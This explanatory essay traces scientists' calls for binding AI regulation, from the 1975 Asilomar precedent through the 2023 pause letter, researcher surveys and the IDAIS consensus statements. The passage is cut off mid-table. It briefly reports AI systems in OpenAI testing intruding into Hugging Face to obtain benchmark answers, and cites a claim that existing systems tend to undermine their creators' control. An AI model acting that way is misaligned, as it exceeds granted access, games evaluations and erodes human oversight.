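# Scientists' calls for binding AI law, from the 2023 open letters to the International Dialogues on AI Safety

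## How scientists regulated themselves at Asilomar in 1975 and 2017

Between 2023 and 2025, many of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence signed public statements about its dangers. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in training the largest systems, and a one-sentence statement of May 2023 addressed the risk of human extinction. Joint statements also came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Most of the signatories wanted governments to set and enforce rules. The usual comparison is with Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for their own experiments in February 1975. Its name has become a byword for a scientific community forging consensus, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025).

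Self-regulation means rules that researchers or companies set for themselves and that no public authority enforces. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or state can break without legal penalty. Binding law is a statute, regulation or treaty whose breach has legal consequences. The 1975 Asilomar conference was only partly self-regulation, because a government agency took over the rules within sixteen months, though people usually cite it as the model case.

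### The 1974 letter and the 1975 conference

By 1973 biologists could make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They could then put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazard. A committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published its response in *Science* in July 1974.

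In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in temporarily halting two types of experiment. One was constructing bacterial DNA that might give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxins it did not already have. The other was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to splice in animal DNA more generally. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the halt would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

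The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's agency for biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. So the biologists wanted a public body involved from the start and offered to stop some of their own work in the meantime. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

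About 150 people came to Asilomar, most of them American scientists, along with company researchers, a few lawyers and sixteen journalists. They had to decide whether to end the pause, and on what terms. They concluded that most of the work should go ahead provided that containment matched the estimated risk, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

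The organisers matched experiments to four levels of containment. Minimal containment meant ordinary clinical practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating or smoking. Low-risk work also required a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures that throw droplets into the air. Moderate-risk work added gloves, filtered vacuum lines and rooms under negative pressure, so that air flows inward. High-risk laboratories needed air locks, exit showers and treatment of all exhaust air and waste. Splicing DNA between bacteria that exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment. DNA from cold-blooded animals generally went into the low-risk category. DNA from warm-blooded animals required moderate containment because it was more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people.

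The scheme used biological barriers as well as physical ones such as walls and air locks. Participants realised at the meeting that they could develop bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and carrier DNA that would grow only in those bacteria. Researchers who used these "disarmed" hosts, once rigorously tested, could in some cases work at a lower level of physical containment. The conference deferred a few experiments altogether because no containment then available was good enough: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. All assignments of experiments to containment levels were provisional.

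The 1975 agreement was more contentious than its reputation suggests. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Cobb recounts that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. Cobb also thinks the participants accepted rules because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher. If so, self-regulation at Asilomar depended partly on the threat of law.

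### How far the rules were binding

The organisers urged scientists to use their document as a guide until national bodies had written codes of practice, which in the United States took until June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", and dissidents in various towns were threatening to get the research regulated or banned locally. Because Fredrickson thought the biologists had begun honourably, his account is good evidence that the purely voluntary phase could not have lasted much longer.

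The NIH (1976) guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They applied to the agency's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 in all. Because they were not regulations, a laboratory that ignored them committed no offence, but it risked losing its grant. In the terms above, they fall between self-regulation and binding law because a public authority enforced them through funding. Other federal research agencies soon agreed to apply the same rules to the work they conducted or funded.

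The US Commerce Department stated in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, describe compliance by companies without NIH money as voluntary. An official history, the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's position, or with Fredrickson's account that the government began testing its existing powers over industry only at the end of 1978, as a possible substitute for a new law.

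In 1977 an interagency committee of government experts recommended a new law, concluding that only a federal statute could extend the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, but scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against them, Congress was divided, and none passed.

Binding law came from city councils instead. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) describes the case of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. In the summer of 1976, the city imposed its own three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. A 1977 ordinance required "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines and banned experiments at the highest containment level. David Baltimore, a 1974 signatory, complained to MIT that the city was forbidding work the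 NIH allowed. When the biotechnology company Biogen arrived in 1980, it helped the city revise the ordinance because it had decided that settled rules were safer for its investment than the uncertainty nearby. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had similar rules.

Biogen badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so its choice is limited evidence of how local rules affect where companies locate, and firms in California looked for towns with lighter rules. Still, the local ordinances did not stop Greater Boston from becoming the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world.

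### What made 1975 workable, and what AI lacks

Biologists could regulate themselves more easily partly because there were few of them. Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so it could more or less be kept under control. AI in 2023 was fairly similar in this respect, because only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable system.

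The comparison starts to fail because the two fields are funded differently. The NIH was the main funder of recombinant DNA research, so it could make recommendations a condition of its grants. Companies pay for the largest AI systems themselves, so no public agency can withhold the money for a training run.

The biologists also ran the experiments in question. The Berg letter's footnotes cite published and unpublished results by several of its signatories, who could begin the moratorium by not running their next experiment. An AI scientist at a university has no such power over what a company trains, and one inside a company usually has to persuade an employer. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for publicly funded researchers to settle with the public how to regulate it.

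Even in 1975, commercial interests were more involved than most participants knew. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out at the time, the whole effort would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

### What the organisers left out

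The patent is part of a larger complaint that the organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety. The historian Susan Wright, quoted by the campaign group Biosafety Now in *spineless again*, argues that they had to exclude the most fundamental questions, about military, industrial and medical uses, because the conference existed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. The most striking omission was biological weapons. The subject seemed closed because a treaty banning them was about to come into force, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The treaty was binding law, but it had no provision for outsiders to verify that states were complying.

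Others objected to who took part. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that such decisions needed public participation. Blue and Hogan also argue on democratic grounds that when technical experts define the problem as one of safety, the public can react to their answer but never gets to ask whether it wants the technology, or for what purpose.

Berg defended the narrow agenda as the reason the meeting worked. It dealt with plausible risks that the people present knew how to reduce. A rough test of this came in February 2025, when about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed subjects ranging from weapons and synthetic cells to Indigenous rights and the ownership of the bioeconomy. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the attendees, but no common rule. Cobb,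 who took part, points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could settle.

The defence of excluding broader questions seems right for the drafting of a technical code, because a four-day conference can agree on rules for pipettes and air locks but probably cannot agree on the future of biology. It does not settle who had the authority to impose the code, which caused the later trouble. Within eighteen months, officials in Cambridge who had the power to pass an ordinance were asking the excluded questions.

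### The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that technology entrepreneurs and academics founded in 2014, held a meeting on AI at the same conference centre in January 2017. The attendees came from AI companies and universities, and included some experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the attendees agreed on a set of principles. Staff distilled a draft list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the attendees. Small groups at the meeting then argued over the wording, and the final list included only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported in a last survey.

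The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups the 23 surviving principles under three headings. Five concern research, including the principles that its goal should be beneficial intelligence and that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including safety, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and the avoidance of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern longer-term issues, such as catastrophic risks and systems that improve or copy themselves.

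The 23 Asilomar AI principles of 2017 do not include a call for legislation. They list how to update legal systems as a research question and recommend a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Two principles come closer. Under one, people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate, which would normally require a statute. Under the other, self-improving systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but it does not specify the measures or who would impose them.

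The 2017 principles were a much weaker form of self-regulation than the biologists' guidelines. A researcher in 1975 could look up an experiment and find out what kind of lab it required, or that it was off limits for now. Nobody could use the 2017 list to decide whether a given training run should go ahead, and no agency was waiting to turn it into conditions of funding. The 90% threshold may partly explain this, since a principle that nearly everyone at a mixed meeting of companies and academics can accept is unlikely to restrict any of them much. California legislators later reproduced all 23 principles in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), but as a resolution, not a statute.

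### The precedent for a pause

Six years after the principles, the Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and defended it by pointing to the earlier Asilomar meeting. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answers the question whether anyone had done something like this before with "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference". According to the FAQs, scientists had halted recombinant DNA experiments over safety hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and the conference then allowed scientists and government experts to prohibit some experiments and write rules for the rest.

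The institute's account of Asilomar is loose. The halt began in 1974 and covered two types of experiment rather than the whole technology, and the conference had no power to prohibit anything. But the actual precedent is in some ways closer to the institute's proposal than its account suggested. The Berg letter came seven months before the conference, about as long as the six-month pause the institute wanted, and the institute's target was also narrow, covering only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Asilomar does show that scientists can pause promising work because of a conjectured danger and resume it without ruining their field.

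The two proposed pauses differed in who would stop and what the pause was for. Berg's committee proposed to halt experiments of its own. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and addressed it to companies. The institute suspected that these companies would also like a pause but felt pressure to compete. The biologists planned to hold a meeting during their pause and have an agency write the guidelines. The institute hoped that the companies would use the time to coordinate, and admitted that its wider proposals would take longer than six months. It suggested computing power as a rough measure of which training runs to pause. That measure could identify which runs to stop, but it would not give companies a way to continue them more safely, as the disarmed bacteria did for the biologists' experiments.

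American universities followed the Asilomar rules because the NIH paid for their research. Private laboratories in 1977 did not depend on such a funder, and the interagency committee concluded that only a federal statute would be enough to regulate them. AI companies in 2023 were in the same position as those laboratories, with no such funder to hold them to rules.

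## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" only if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

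The drafters wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The drafters proposed no public authority to enforce the protocols, so this part of the plan is self-regulation with outside auditors. In a footnote, they claimed "legal precedent" for the standard and cited the OECD AI Principles as an example. Those principles are a recommendation to governments and do not legally bind companies.

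The pause letter calls for law near its end, in a list of seven things that developers should help policymakers set up. Regulatory authorities for AI, liability for the harm it causes and compulsory tracking of large pools of computing power would require legislation in most countries. Companies could adopt audits, certification and watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-made text or images) voluntarily or under a legal duty, and the letter does not specify which. The last two items, public money for safety research and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, need funding more than legislation.

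### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no policy proposal, legal instrument or deadline, and it does not call on anyone in particular to act.

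The center deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said a long list of interventions "dilutes the message", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The center wanted experts who worried privately about extinction to learn how many of their colleagues did too. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks went further and called for new institutions and for as much international effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. But the signatories endorsed only the sentence, which a person can accept and still oppose every proposed AI law.

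### Why companies would not stop alone

The argument for government action starts from competition. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If one stops alone, it loses customers, staff and investors to the other, which builds the dangerous system anyway. So each keeps training unless it can be sure the other has stopped, which is hard to check from outside a private data centre. A government could order both to stop at the same time and send inspectors to check that they had.

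How much law this requires depends on what the laboratories want. The Future of Life Institute argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. If so, a voluntary commitment might be enough, provided every laboratory joined and could check on the others. But if a laboratory would gain by pressing ahead even when its rivals had paused, only a rule with penalties would stop it.

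For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed signatories who disagreed on this point. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, blamed the companies' lack of trust in one another. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers stop them. Perilli's view makes the stronger case for law, because a voluntary promise would not stop people who want to break it.

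National law reaches only the companies within a country's jurisdiction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, told CNN in May 2023 that he had not signed the letter because people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That may be true, but the argument would not justify a halt of several years.

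The argument from competition was still current in July 2026, when AI company employees petitioned for government help in slowing down. According to Fortune (2026), experts said no company could credibly slow down alone, and the laboratories wanted a neutral arrangement holding them all to the same rules at the same time.

### What happened when the six months ran out

The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without a pause, and no government had imposed a moratorium. Google had announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but he also said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done what the letter asked for a while, for its own reasons.

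In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies could not or would not say when a slowdown might happen. The institute pointed to progress elsewhere, citing the European Union's strengthened draft AI law and hearings in the US Congress. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed and noted that no new laws had passed.

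By then the institute, which in March had asked the companies to act first, was asking mainly for compulsory rules. It wanted owners of large concentrations of computing power to be required to register them, and developers to be required to prove a powerful system safe before they could get a licence to deploy it.

### What the signatures prove

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public on 29 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 within two months, which does not fit the institute's counts.

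Some early signatures on the pause letter were false. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that people had added names "incorrectly and maliciously". The institute then tightened its checks, but vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Its staff had consulted a few experts and heads of campaign groups during the drafting. The other signatories first saw the letter when they were asked to sign it.

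The extinction statement had far fewer names than the pause letter, but the Center for AI Safety confirmed each by email or personal contact. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports more than 350 signatories at its release. Hinton signed it, though he is not among the pause letter's listed signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

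None of those three company heads appears among the pause letter's listed signatories either, although three DeepMind researchers do. The pause would have delayed their next models, while the one-sentence statement committed them to nothing. Elon Musk did sign the letter, but he incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month.

A count of signatures cannot show how common a view is, because nobody knows how many experts read the text and declined to sign. A signature also does not prove agreement. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist whom the institute lists among its most prominent signatories, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory admitted not having read the whole letter.

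They did agree on regulation, since none of them thought AI could be left entirely to the free market. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data without making OpenAI stop its work. Vardi and two others mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. The sample is tiny and includes only signatories, so it provides no evidence about researchers who refused to sign. Still, it suggests that signing was better evidence of wanting some regulation than of supporting the pause.

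### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who would not sign an open letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of those contacted, 2,778 took part, or 15%. The median respondent put the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%, and the mean was 16%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

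These figures are uncertain. When the team asked a different random group about extinction *through loss of control over AI*, the median was higher, at 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be the likelier event. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation without specifying any mechanism. Grace and colleagues later checked for participation bias and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but worried researchers could still have been more likely to reply.

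Respondents to the survey also chose the speed of global AI progress that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes competition as a reason to oppose a pause. Even so, only about 35% preferred slower progress, while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. Support for safety research was much higher, with 70% wanting society to prioritise it more.

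O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, thought asking for probabilities hides how varied researchers' worries are. The University College London team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of those invited. They asked what one thing about AI worried people most, and sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs, while only 3% named existential risk.

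The 3% for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* includes the full table, which lists alignment and control separately at 4%, advanced AI at 2% and human disempowerment at 1%. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. That is close to the figure for malicious use.

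The two surveys can be reconciled, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation. Grace's respondents were more concerned about false information than about any other scenario on a list of eleven. Researchers who worried about AI did not usually oppose it. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

More recent evidence also shows that experts' priorities are scattered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who each picked three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%.

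None of these results measures support for binding law. The closest evidence is a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from Grace's survey. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. The audience was not a sample of researchers, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but the gap is a good reason not to treat any list of volunteers as a poll.

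### Objections from three directions

The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the letter within days. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. But they also wanted law, and were more specific than the letter's drafters, calling for rules that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media.

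The institute replied that the two sets of concerns were compatible, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and proposed liability directive. Some laws can serve both, since liability and audits can address discrimination as well as catastrophe. But a rule that applies only to the largest training runs would not cover a small, biased hiring program. The London survey suggests that many researchers' priorities are closer to Gebru and Bender's than to the institute's.

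Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, refused to sign because he disagreed with the premise. He thought existing systems were far from human-level intelligence, so a pause would only slow the growth of knowledge. He accepted regulation of products that reach the public but opposed regulation of research and development. The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but thought that if it was right, the consequences were too serious to ignore.

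LeCun's distinction matters to lawmakers because a licence to deploy a system applies later than a limit on training it. Such a licence works only if systems are harmless before release. Fortune reported in July 2026 that an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came from OpenAI's internal testing, in which the systems were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. A law that applied only from deployment would have come too late to prevent the intrusion.

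Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that making superhuman AI safe could take decades and a failure could kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and was willing to have states bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. Nate Soares, who ran the research institute Yudkowsky had founded, signed the letter anyway.

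The institute hoped that even a short pause would build political will for slower reforms. Yudkowsky's criticism of the pause's length still had merit, because the length was not tied to any test of safety. The letter said that powerful systems should be developed only once people were confident that the risks were manageable, but it did not say who would decide.

### The prohibition proposed in 2025

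The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it instead of an end date. The prohibition would stay in force until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

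The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have ended unless someone renewed it, whereas the prohibition in the 2025 statement would last until its supporters' conditions were met, possibly forever. The letter would have stopped the next round of training at a few companies, while the statement would let them build stronger models short of superintelligence. A prohibition also implies a law, unlike a pause by agreement, but the statement contains no enforcement mechanism and is not addressed to any government.

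It is unclear which systems the prohibition would cover. The text introducing the statement describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that systems would reach considerably earlier. The release also quotes Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had advised on the 2023 letter, as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" and sounds more like a licensing system.

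The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out such a halt. According to the Center for AI Safety, the writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Alexander's defence is fair for a one-sentence text, but the missing details are difficult. A legislature would have to choose who certifies that scientists agree, and inspectors would need a way to recognise a forbidden system before a company finished building it.

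## What the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked governments to do

Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had been working since October 2023 on the details missing from the *Statement on Superintelligence*. They met four times, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, in Beijing, in Venice and in Shanghai, and issued a joint statement each time. They asked governments for compulsory registration, outside audits and proof of safety, most of which would need legislation, but were vaguer about what states should promise one another.

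### How the meetings work

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted to inform talks between governments. They published their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit.

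CHAI, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, ran the first meeting. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop it, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the dialogues since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and was an independent non-profit by May 2025, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's overview page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

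At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing risks and possible regulation and agreed on a statement, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The Venice meeting that September followed the same order, with policymakers and the former Irish president Mary Robinson joining on the second day. So most signatories had a chance to argue about the contents before signing, unlike most people who signed the pause letter.

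The model for these meetings is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control there without speaking for their governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the comparison and credits Pugwash with helping to prepare later treaties. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so the magazine is not a neutral source.

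Diplomats call such unofficial talks track II diplomacy. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) used research on track II diplomacy to advise organisers of similar events. They thought these events were a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

One weakness of the Pugwash comparison is that companies, not governments, build most frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so they could comply with a limit on testing by stopping their own tests. If they accept a limit on frontier models, they also have to impose it on companies at home, which may be why so much of the IDAIS statements concerns domestic regulation.

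### Who signed

Nineteen people signed at Ditchley. They included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter, but not Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statements from the Beijing meeting onward. FAR.AI's announcement of that meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Hinton among the attendees. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says his July 2025 visit to China was apparently his first, so he may have joined the Beijing meeting remotely. Concordia AI is a Chinese safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

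Several signatories worked for companies that the proposed rules would cover, though their signatures did not commit their employers to anything. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. The Shanghai signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI.

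Other signatories were close to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements, and a senior official of Singapore's technology regulator signed the Venice statement. The signatures show that some well-connected people in rival countries could accept the same text. But each group was invited and had only about 20 to 35 people, so the signatures don't show how many AI scientists agree.

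### How the demands changed

The Ditchley signatories recommended compulsory registration for creating, selling or using models above a certain level of capability, including copies and variants of open-source models. IDAIS's Beijing statement, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extended registration to training runs and allowed a threshold based on computing power. The extension is useful because a government can count chips before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is done.

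At Ditchley the scientists also wanted governments to require independent audits of developers' security and model safety. They proposed "clear red lines", meaning things an AI system must never do or be able to do, but did not list any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down it and every copy immediately. That would be very hard to enforce for an open-source model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The Beijing signatories listed red lines but dropped the explicit demand for shutdown, and referred instead to giving governments "levers" to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating.

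The first three statements all place the burden of proof on developers, but they differ on whom a developer must convince. Under the Ditchley statement, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training too. The Chinese version is stronger than the English, stating that developers *must* prove this to regulators to obtain their approval, which amounts to a licence. Russell similarly said in the press release that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

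The Beijing signatories still expected developers to "convincingly demonstrate" safety but did not say who would judge this. They accepted rigorous tests as one form of proof, along with quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, no longer accepted tests as enough, because testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. It called for developers to submit a safety case, which is generally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The statement defined the term more strictly, as a quantitative analysis that would convince "the scientific community" that the design is safe.

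The spending target became less specific over time. At Ditchley the signatories called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They repeated the one-third figure in Beijing. In Venice they asked instead for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending, with money from states, philanthropists, companies and experts.

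None of these was a demand for a legal minimum. Outsiders could at least hold a company to the fraction in the first two statements, though the signatories did not define what counts as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach one third partly by relabelling such work as safety research. The Venice funds would partly avoid this problem because independent researchers would spend the money, but nobody could tell whether a given sum met the target.

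The international demands grew from a "coordination process" at Ditchley to a proposal in Beijing that a country's access to global markets should depend on its regulations meeting common standards, as judged by an international audit. If a country let its companies skip registration, for example, other countries would close their markets to its AI products. Losing export markets would cost developers money, which addresses Hinton's worry in 2023 that Chinese developers would carry on if Americans stopped. The threat would have much less effect on a military programme, or on a company with enough customers at home.

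The Venice signatories wanted national AI safety authorities first, then an international body to coordinate them and a global plan for emergencies. They said that "in the longer term" states should create a regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. This is the closest the first three statements come to a worldwide prohibition.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 mostly restates earlier ones, as Concordia AI observed. It calls for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had described loss of control largely as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

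A fifth meeting was due in early 2026, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. No English-language report or statement from it seems to have appeared by December 2026. The organisers may have postponed it or held it privately.

### What the five red lines forbid

The Beijing list was explicitly incomplete, and its authors expected to add to it. It has five entries:

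| Red line | What no AI system should do | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
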